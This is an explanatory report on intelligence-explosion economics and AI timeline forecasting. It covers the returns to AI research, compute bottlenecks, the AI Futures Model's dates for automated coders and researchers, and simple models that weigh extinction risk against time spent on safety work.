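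Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might take off, gave an example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. One AI takes three months to write three research papers, and its discoveries double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. The next doubling takes four papers. Two AIs write them in two months, so progress accelerates despite diminishing returns. If the next doubling took eight papers instead, the two AIs would need four months and progress would slow. Six papers would keep the pace constant, which corresponds to r = 1.

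Researchers estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates, with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most of their ranges include 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else held research back, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill, in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. This matters because a small error is enough to move r across 1.

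Kwa's ranges mostly imply an r well below 1, since his β starts at 0.3 and his α cannot exceed 0.35. Part of the difference comes from how software progress is measured. Kwa puts it at fivefold a year, while the research organisation Forethought, which counts gains in ability as well as efficiency, puts it at sixteenfold. When measured gains are larger, the same loss of easy ideas gives a smaller β. An r from one model therefore cannot be used in another without adjustment.

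### Forethought's model

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models software progress from the point when AI can fully automate AI research. It assumes that the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so total labour rises 900-fold while compute stays fixed. Software progress jumps to a faster pace, then accelerates or slows depending on r. Growth eventually stops because r falls as software approaches the limits of what any algorithm could achieve, which the paper places 6 to 16 factors of ten away.

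One estimate of the initial speedup in software progress ranges from 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x. A survey of five AI researchers implied 10x when they estimated the total effect, and 28x when they estimated each source of gain separately. Interviews about how people would cope with less compute implied 21x.

The Cobb-Douglas function gives a 15x speedup in software progress. The paper sets α at 0.5 and applies a further penalty to parallel work, since researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by 2.8x, and making each one think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. The paper uses a median below all these estimates, partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

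Their median r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision, and adjusted it several times:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI.
- They raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run.
- They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing.
- They lowered it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines on which to find fresh ideas.
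- They lowered it to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before full automation arrived.

Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, and the first two rest largely on judgement. The authors put the probability of acceleration after the initial jump at about 60%. That figure follows from their range, because they gave equal weight to equal proportional steps between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1.

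They also find a probability of about 60% that software alone would produce more than three years' worth of overall AI progress in one year, and about 20% for more than ten years' worth. These figures depend as much on the initial speedup as on r. Under their assumption that software has provided half of recent progress, three years of overall progress take six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speedup is enough, even if r is exactly 1, and about 60% of their range for the initial speedup lies above sixfold. At the median values, each doubling of software at first comes only about 3% faster than the one before.

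The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers deserve little confidence. Holding compute fixed probably makes the result too low, since companies would keep buying chips. The model also assumes that nobody pauses the work to check its safety, which makes the result too high for a cautious company.

### Would compute hold research back?

In a Cobb-Douglas model, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Many economists doubt this, because researchers eventually have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. In his 2023 talk, Davidson described an extreme form of this objection, in which no amount of AI labour can make progress more than two or three times as fast.

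A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, can represent either position:

F = (γC^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, and additional labour achieves less and less without more compute. With compute fixed, even unlimited labour cannot raise output above γ^(1/ρ) times its starting level. If the inputs have equal weight, this ceiling is 2x for ρ = −1 and 32x for ρ = −0.2. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives about 30x for the second case. The possible speedup is therefore very large when ρ is just below zero and shrinks to almost none as ρ becomes strongly negative.

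The choice of formula makes little difference to estimates of AI's effect today, so the dispute is mainly about what happens after AI takes over the research. With equal weights and 8.4 times the labour, Cobb-Douglas gives a software speedup of 2.9x and the CES function with ρ = −0.2 gives 2.6x. With Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour and no penalty for parallel work, Cobb-Douglas gives 30x and the CES function gives 10x.

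In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour and compute replace each other. They collected data on wages, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using a lot more of it per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu measured this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

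Their first calculation gave 2.58, which would make compute a weak obstacle. They then considered the possibility that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. In that case, a company that doubles both its research compute and the size of its largest training run can run no more full-size experiments than before. Under this assumption the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero would mean that more labour is useless without more experiments.

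In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ below 1 rules out a software explosion unless software can accelerate without any growth in research effort, which they consider implausible. Whether an explosion is possible therefore depends on how large experiments have to be, which they cannot determine from their data. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

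The first estimate is not robust either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu recalculated the price of compute.

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that AI researchers would find ways to use less compute, such as choosing experiments more carefully or learning from small tests what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, though small tests may reveal little about the largest models. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed skill at extrapolating makes no difference, so this reply works only if AI keeps getting better at it. Davidson adds that some improvements, such as better prompts or tools for an existing model, take little compute to develop. More efficient software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can support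 more experiments as well as more AI labour.

The size of the final training run may also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past algorithmic advances worked best, or only, in very large models. If future advances are similar, automated researchers could invent excellent algorithms but have to wait for enough chips to benefit from them. Estimates of r from years of rapid compute growth would then be too high for a period of fixed compute.

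### Feedback before full automation

Today's AI does part of the research, so models that assume full automation or fixed human productivity don't describe the present well. Tadepalli lets automation spread gradually and separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute on tasks that are already automated. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do.

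An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. A large gain in one cannot make up for too little of the other, so each has its own r, and the smaller r determines whether an explosion occurs.

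Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92 in logarithmic terms) by the growth of research staff (0.86). He measures capability with METR's time horizons. Under his assumptions about how research divides into short and long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Even with no substitution between tasks, as in Amdahl's law, the central estimate would be about 1.35.

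Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects only the spread of the published evidence. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. A more robust result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else in the model combined.

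Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop between AI and AI research already sustains itself. They multiply three effects: how much additional research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise AI's abilities, and how much more able AI adds to research. They use published estimates for the first two. They conclude that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

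The paper estimates how close AI has come by spreading the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The result is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold even though 4x is, according to the paper, very likely an overestimate. Reaching the threshold would require roughly a tenfold uplift over 16 points. Staff have since reported a 12x uplift, but this does not show that AI has crossed the threshold, because the newer models also score higher and because a gain in labour raises total research effort by a smaller factor. The 12x figure is consistent with the paper's expectation that the gain per point is rising.

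They also point out that the loop could work for some abilities and not others. AI may get much better at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as making code run faster, but improve slowly at work that is harder to judge. A self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms would then bring forward a milestone such as the Automated Coder more than it would bring forward AI that outperforms experts at almost everything.

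### How long each round takes

In the standard equations, software becomes infinitely good by a finite date if r stays above 1. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but claims about how sudden an intelligence explosion would be are often based on these equations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, August 2026) shows that such a sudden rise is harder to achieve than the equations imply.

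Ord starts from the same feedback, in which labour equals compute times efficiency, and arrives at the same threshold. He points out that the equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery instantly helped to produce the next. But a company has to develop a better system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it has a minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any given period, so software cannot become infinitely good in that time, however much each cycle adds.

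An infinite rise would require each cycle of improvement to keep getting shorter, with its length approaching zero. Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years. Such a pattern is unlikely for AI because training runs can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues report. Companies can shorten training runs or improve existing models without retraining, but probably not without limit.

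If cycles could shrink to a month but no further, and each one doubled efficiency, software would still improve at a steady exponential rate of about 4,000-fold a year. Ord considers it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortened the cycle, continue at a fast but constant rate once the cycle reached its minimum length, and level off as software approached its limits.

Measuring an r above 1 today is therefore only some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, because that also depends on how returns and generation times change later. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times. He does not find his result reassuring, because even if AI research ran at a constant ten times its human pace, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

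## Simulations and extrapolations that turn pace into dates

A milestone four years away at the old pace is two years away at a constant 2x. If the pace itself keeps changing, forecasters have to add up the progress made along the way. Let p(t) be the pace t years from now, as a multiple of the old one, and let D be the distance to the milestone in years of progress at the old pace. The milestone arrives after T years, where

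∫₀ᵀ p(t) dt = D

Suppose the pace starts at 2x and doubles every year, so p(t) = 2 × 2^t. Its integral from 0 to T is 2 × (2^T − 1)/ln 2. Setting this equal to 4 gives 2^T = 1 + 2 ln 2, or about 2.39, so T is about 1.25 years. The table gives T for other growth rates and for starting paces of 1.3x and 3x, the ends of the range that METR thought plausible for Anthropic.

| Pace today | Wait if the pace stays constant | If it doubles every two years | If it doubles every year | If it doubles every six months |
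|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 2x | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.25 years | 1.0 years |
| 3x | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |

Growth in the speedup matters as much as its present size. If a milestone is four years away at the old pace, a speedup of 1.3x that doubles every six months reaches it slightly sooner than a constant 3x. For distant milestones, growth matters more. Twenty years of progress at the old pace take ten years at a constant 2x, but only three if the pace starts at 2x and doubles every year. A speedup can also fade. If the pace starts at 2x and the excess over the old pace halves every year, the four-year milestone takes about 2.8 years.

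Forecasters estimate how the pace grows either by extending a trend or by simulating how better AI speeds up AI research. They can infer little about that growth from a single measurement of the pace.

### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

The simulations build on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which left this feedback out. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the method. Cotra made five guesses at how much compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. One guess came from the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected when developers would have that much effective compute, assuming steady growth, and got a date in the 2050s.

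In 2023 Tom Davidson's full takeoff model added the feedback from automation to AI research. The model divides that research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks. The user estimates how much effective compute an AI needs to do all of the tasks, and how much less it needs to do 20% of them. The model raises the automated share gradually between those points, and each increase speeds up the research that leads to the next. If full automation needs 10,000 times the effective compute of 20% automation, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing the gap would take four years without feedback and less with it. Including the feedback moved the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043.

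Epoch AI's GATE model uses the same interpolation between 20% and 100% automation and also simulates the wider economy. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes the researchers' surprise at how early the effects on growth appear. With the default settings, economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year takes 50% to 70% automation.

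Davidson's date now looks late, mainly because compute and algorithms both improved faster than he assumed. With updated growth rates, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the update moved the date about as far as adding the feedback loop had.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced guesses about the brain with trends in what AI can do. Its model takes as inputs a leading company's research staff and its compute for training, for experiments and for running AI systems. AI and human coders determine how fast the company can carry out experiments, and compute limits how many it can run. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The results improve the software, which raises effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and improves its research taste, and the cycle repeats. Forecasters run the model many times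 with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the spread of arrival dates forms the timeline.

The same equations apply throughout, but different parts of them dominate at different stages.

**From today to the Automated Coder (AC)**, AI takes over more and more coding. The main unknown is how much effective compute it takes to automate coding fully.

**From AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** Coding no longer limits research, so progress depends on experiment compute and on how quickly AI acquires research taste. In August the project's forecasters estimated that a top researcher's taste is 4 to 4.35 times as valuable as a median researcher's.

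**From SAR to superintelligence.** In this stage, AI directs the research. Progress accelerates if the AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas run out, which is the economic models' condition r > 1 applied to taste. With Eli Lifland's December 2025 settings, improvements in taste alone could sustain an acceleration in 38% of runs.

The model's weakest output is the date of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which comes from this last stage. The model simulates AI research, and the modellers describe their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

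An earlier version handled the later stages more simply. In a reconstruction given in a comment on the AI newsletter Interconnects, the forecaster starts from an estimate that people without AI might need about five years to get from fully automated coding to fully automated research. The forecaster then calculates how long the same progress would take with AI's help, using the integral above with D = 5. At a constant 5x speedup, it would take one year.

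In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also began to simulate the training of each new model. This change added training time, which Ord's generation time also includes, and made very fast takeoffs less common in the simulations.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model needs a measurable trend that leads to AC, and it originally used METR's time horizon. The forecaster guesses what length of coding task would correspond to AC and calculates how much effective compute it would take to get there.

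The forecast date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog explains why it might be. Suppose AI starts a task ahead of a person but the person progresses faster, and the time horizon is the point at which the person catches up. If AI has a head start of 10 points and gains 1 point an hour to the person's 2, the person catches up after 10 hours. If AI gains 1.5 points an hour, that takes 20 hours, and at 1.75 it takes 40, so each doubling needs half as much improvement as the last. Once AI's rate equals the person's, the horizon is infinite. Lifland finds the argument stronger for long tasks, because going from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten.

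A small difference in this setting builds up over many doublings. Suppose AC is 15 doublings away and the next one takes six months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, AC arrives in four years. If they all take equally long, it arrives in seven and a half years, and if each takes 10% longer, in almost sixteen. In the December 2025 model, changing this setting alone moves AC from 2028 to 2049. The later date comes from a plain exponential, which arguably fits the recent trend and in which every doubling requires the same increase in effective compute. That date is probably so late because the model also allows for slower growth in compute and staff, so a requirement that AI doesn't meet in the next few years takes much longer to reach.

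Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore added two other methods. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the labour uplift for programming alone. They assume that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months and that AC corresponds to 20x. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028.

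This method is less sensitive to errors in today's uplift than one might expect. Kokotajlo thought the lowest credible value was about 1.04x, and starting there would delay AC only until spring 2030. Doubling the doubling time to ten months has almost as large an effect. His five months came partly from surveys at Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Staff probably exaggerate, but if they always exaggerate the uplift above 1x by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. However, the surveys covered different groups, and the 1.25x came from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code.

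The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's annual revenue rises with its models' abilities. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a company with an AC would earn, then calculate when the leading company's models will reach the corresponding score. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers.

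Kokotajlo found it encouraging that the methods gave him almost the same date. They are not fully independent, though, because one person chose the inputs for all of them and all use the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Their August forecasts for AC still differed widely after they adjusted for what the model leaves out.

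| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

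### The November 2026 update

METR's report on Anthropic appeared less than three months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the fastest of the three, had put the probability of the 1.7x speedup that Lifland and colleagues drew from the report at less than 4%. The forecasters kept the model but discarded the simulated runs that did not match that speedup. They also made several simpler forecasts of SAR.

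| Method | Assumption | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds a larger factor of uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels at Anthropic | AI keeps taking over research tasks as it has recently | Late 2027 |
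| Davidson's toy model | Software improvements alone cause an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Lifland's median for SAR had been around 2030. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

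The simpler methods mostly leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late. Staff surveys may overstate uplift, which would make the date based on them too early. Davidson's toy model assumes an explosion, so it cannot count as separate evidence that one is coming. Several methods use Anthropic data covering much the same period, so an unusual year at that company could bias them together.

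The filtered model gives an earlier date than the taste extrapolation partly because it assumes that AI is already further along. In its median run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Preliminary results mentioned by Halstead give this some support. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste in tests by P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, though only on tasks with checkable answers. If AI's taste is worse on open-ended questions, February 2027 is too early.

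All these forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, and that condition may not hold. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for all the leading companies to slow down voluntarily, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support the idea while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang oppose it. If SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 45%.

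### How filtering magnifies an error

Keeping only the simulation runs that match a measurement can also improve estimates of things nobody has measured. Runs in which AI already speeds up progress by 1.7x probably also have fast automation or quickly improving research taste, so keeping only those runs changes the forecast for every later stage. This method is sound if the measurement is accurate and the model contains realistic runs that match it.

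An invented example shows how uncertainty about the measured speedup affects the forecast. Of 1,000 runs, 800 have a present speedup of 1.2x and reach SAR in 2030, 160 have 1.4x and reach it in 2028, and 40 have 1.7x and reach it in early 2027. If investigators report a speedup of 1.7x, keeping only the 1.7x runs gives early 2027. But they might report 1.7x when the true speedup is lower. Suppose they are six times as likely to report 1.7x when the true speedup is 1.7x as when it is 1.2x, and three times as likely when it is 1.4x as when it is 1.2x. Multiplying the number of runs in each group by its relative likelihood gives weights of 800 for the 1.2x runs, 480 for the 1.4x runs and 240 for the 1.7x runs. The 1.2x runs have slightly more than half the total weight, so the median stays in 2030.

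That calculation relies on the model's original odds, which were partly guesswork. The forecasters could reasonably conclude that the model made 1.7x too rare. But then the few surviving runs may also be poor guides, since some reached 1.7x only through an unusual combination of inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

An error in the measurement also affects the estimated growth of the speedup. When the forecasters added a second condition, a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later, because runs that met only the November condition had typically been accelerating faster. Two estimates six months apart are a weak basis for a growth rate. If the speedup rose from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November, and the excess over 1x continues to grow exponentially, that excess doubles every 3.3 months and AI speeds up progress tenfold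 by November 2027. If the true November figure was 1.4x, the excess doubles every six months and the tenfold speedup arrives in early 2029, more than doubling the wait from November 2026.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the same point about exponentials in general: small differences in acceleration can produce dramatic differences in dates.

### How the forecasts have moved

The group published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It described an intelligence explosion in 2027, the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, though not his median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The scenario was meant to be faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

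AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used the superhuman coder as its milestone, which is slightly stronger than AC. A superhuman coder does a company's coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. With Lifland's settings, the model's estimate for this milestone was December 2028, but he distrusted the result and gave 2030 as his own median.

The new model of December 2025 moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later. Lifland's settings gave a date of late 2030, and his own median estimate was mid-2032. Most of the change came from modelling AI's contribution to research before full automation differently, and less came from new evidence about AI. Kokotajlo wrote that his intuition still favoured earlier dates but that he was mostly deferring to the model.

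A later median does not rule out an early date, and Lifland still gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027. Some critics nonetheless took the later dates as a refutation. Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that national policy had been built on a fantasy.

In February 2026 the forecasters compared their scenario with events. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they found progress at about two-thirds of the expected pace and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this average relied mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded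 the prediction. In August they estimated overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and in November they found that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Estimates of AI's help with research thus went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months. That help probably grew quickly, but the forecasters also changed how they estimated it, from surveys and judgement to METR's investigation. The December 2025 revision had made the dates later largely by lowering the estimate of how much AI would help before full automation. If METR is right, the revision lowered that estimate too much.

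The median forecasts have therefore been unreliable, moving later by years and then earlier by years, but the ranges have a better record. Lifland's August range for AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, wide enough to include his new forecast. The forecasts are also for different milestones, namely superhuman coders, AC, SAR and AGI. Until August 2026, the forecasters had not settled whether their dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown.

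Others failed to foresee the acceleration too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Anthropic came closer about six weeks before METR's report, when it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in a document on Claude Opus 5.5.

### Dissenting forecasts

Forecasters who accept METR's finding mostly disagree about the dates it implies. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is March 2028. Mother Jones describes the consensus, even among the people most worried about extreme risks from AI, as a few years rather than a few months. Thomas Kwa's model, which predates the report, has a median of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research.

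In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) withdraws much of his earlier support for the claim that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24x. If Anthropic did this, a total speedup of 2x would leave at most 1.6x for AI and all other causes combined.

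He also doubts the large uplifts that Anthropic's staff report. In Greenblatt's model, a company whose AI made all its researchers work seven times as fast would rather lose 98% of them, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up that AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour uplift of about 1.3x and only 10% to 12% faster progress. If progress stayed 12% faster, a milestone four years away would arrive five months early.

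The true figure is probably higher, as Tadepalli accepts. OpenAI's question compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, so it missed whatever help GPT-5.2 already provided. But the survey asked people what they would sacrifice, which is harder to exaggerate, and its result is a serious reason to doubt that 1.7x holds across the industry. Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with its rivals' public models in late 2026 even though its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI's help were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

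Naam estimates the gap between benchmarks and real work. At Google, AI completes 80% of real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes after adjusting for faulty or ambiguous tasks. Time horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to only five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. But the gap at OpenAI has been widening, and if that continues, the error in forecasts based on benchmarks will grow each year. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

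In the AI Futures Model, an AI that can do all AI research (SAR) soon improves itself until it surpasses experts in nearly every field (TED-AI). Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They expect AI to need data from medicine, business or engineering that research inside an AI company cannot supply. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, so its results are not evidence against this view. Someone who holds it could accept SAR in 2027 and still expect TED-AI many years later.

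## Models of how extinction risk depends on arrival date and safety work

If superintelligence arrives four years earlier than expected, people have four fewer years to make it safe. They also spend four fewer years exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might end. To weigh these effects, models separate two kinds of risk. Transition risk is the one-off chance that launching superintelligence causes extinction. Background risk is the chance of extinction from anything else, and it accumulates every year.

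The usual assumption is that transition risk falls by a constant percentage for each year of preparation:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt)

Here P₀ is the risk of launching today, t is the number of years people wait, and λ is the rate of safety progress. If λ is 0.1, the risk falls by about 10% a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same curve in his work on life expectancy.

### When waiting stops helping

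Binder (2021) used this curve to work out how long humanity should wait if its only goal is to survive. The economist Gan builds on the same trade-off in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

Let δ be the background risk per year. The chance of surviving until year t without superintelligence is e^(−δt). Humanity must then survive the launch as well, so its overall chance is

V(t) = e^(−δt) × (1 − P(t))

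The derivative of V is e^(−δt) × [λP − δ(1 − P)]. Inside the brackets, λP is the yearly fall in transition risk, and δ(1 − P) is the yearly loss from background risk, which matters only if the launch would have gone well. Waiting helps as long as the gain exceeds the loss. The best time to launch is when λP = δ(1 − P), which gives

P* = δ/(λ + δ)

In Binder's example, transition risk falls by 10% a year and background risk is 0.1% a year. The chance of survival is then highest if launch happens when transition risk has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, it takes 30 years to fall that far. Launching at once gives humanity an 80% chance of survival, waiting ten years gives 92%, and waiting all 30 gives 96%, so the first decade brings most of the benefit.

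| Rate of safety progress (λ) | Background risk per year (δ) | Launch when transition risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 72 years |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9 years |
| 0.02 | 1% | 33% | None |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 1% | 2.0% | 5 years |

When safety progress is slow (λ = 0.02), the justified wait falls from 72 years to zero if background risk rises from 0.1% to 1% a year.

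A government may accept more risk than is best for humanity because it also cares about its own survival. If it sees a 1% chance each year that a rival will destroy it, the formula implies it should launch once the risk is down to 9%. Publishing a new safety technique could then backfire. If the technique cuts the risk from 12% to 8%, the government launches at once. Without the technique, it would have waited, and others might have persuaded it to wait longer.

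The model assumes that a safe superintelligence removes all background risk. If it removed only half, the harm from waiting would halve, and the best launch risk over any fixed period would fall from 1% to about 0.5%. The model also assumes that background risk never falls by itself. Extinction is then certain in the long run without superintelligence, so under the formula it is always best to launch eventually.

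### Other technologies, war and cheaper chips

The background risk depends on which dangers it includes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) starts with dangers that already exist, using estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per century, and natural risks and pandemics add much less. The total is about 0.003% a year.

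McAleese guesses that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these figures, a year of delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

Including risks from future technologies changes the comparison. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, with similar figures for other dangers that people may create. Together they come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is a little under 0.1% a year, so one more year of safety research still reduces risk more than it adds.

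But the risk may not be spread evenly over time. A dangerous technology could arrive in a particular decade, and a safe superintelligence that came first might protect people from it. If superintelligence comes later, people have to survive both. McAleese considers this the best argument for speeding up AI but points out that doing so also leaves less time to prepare. With his numbers, bringing superintelligence forward by ten years would avoid a 3% risk from another technology but add ten percentage points of AI risk.

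Other assumptions can reverse that result. In *Differential technological development*, Beckstead applied a simple model to a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. He found that faster AI could easily reduce overall exposure to the most extreme risks, because humanity would spend less time facing the ones that don't come from AI.

Delay can also change the transition risk itself. McAleese discusses three ways this could happen:

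- A war between major powers, or just worse relations, could end cooperation on safety and start a race.
- Chips keep getting cheaper, so a later launch could put superintelligence within reach of many more groups, including some with no safety staff. This is known as a hardware overhang.
- Genetic engineering might produce more intelligent people, who could be better at making AI safe. They would probably speed up AI as well.

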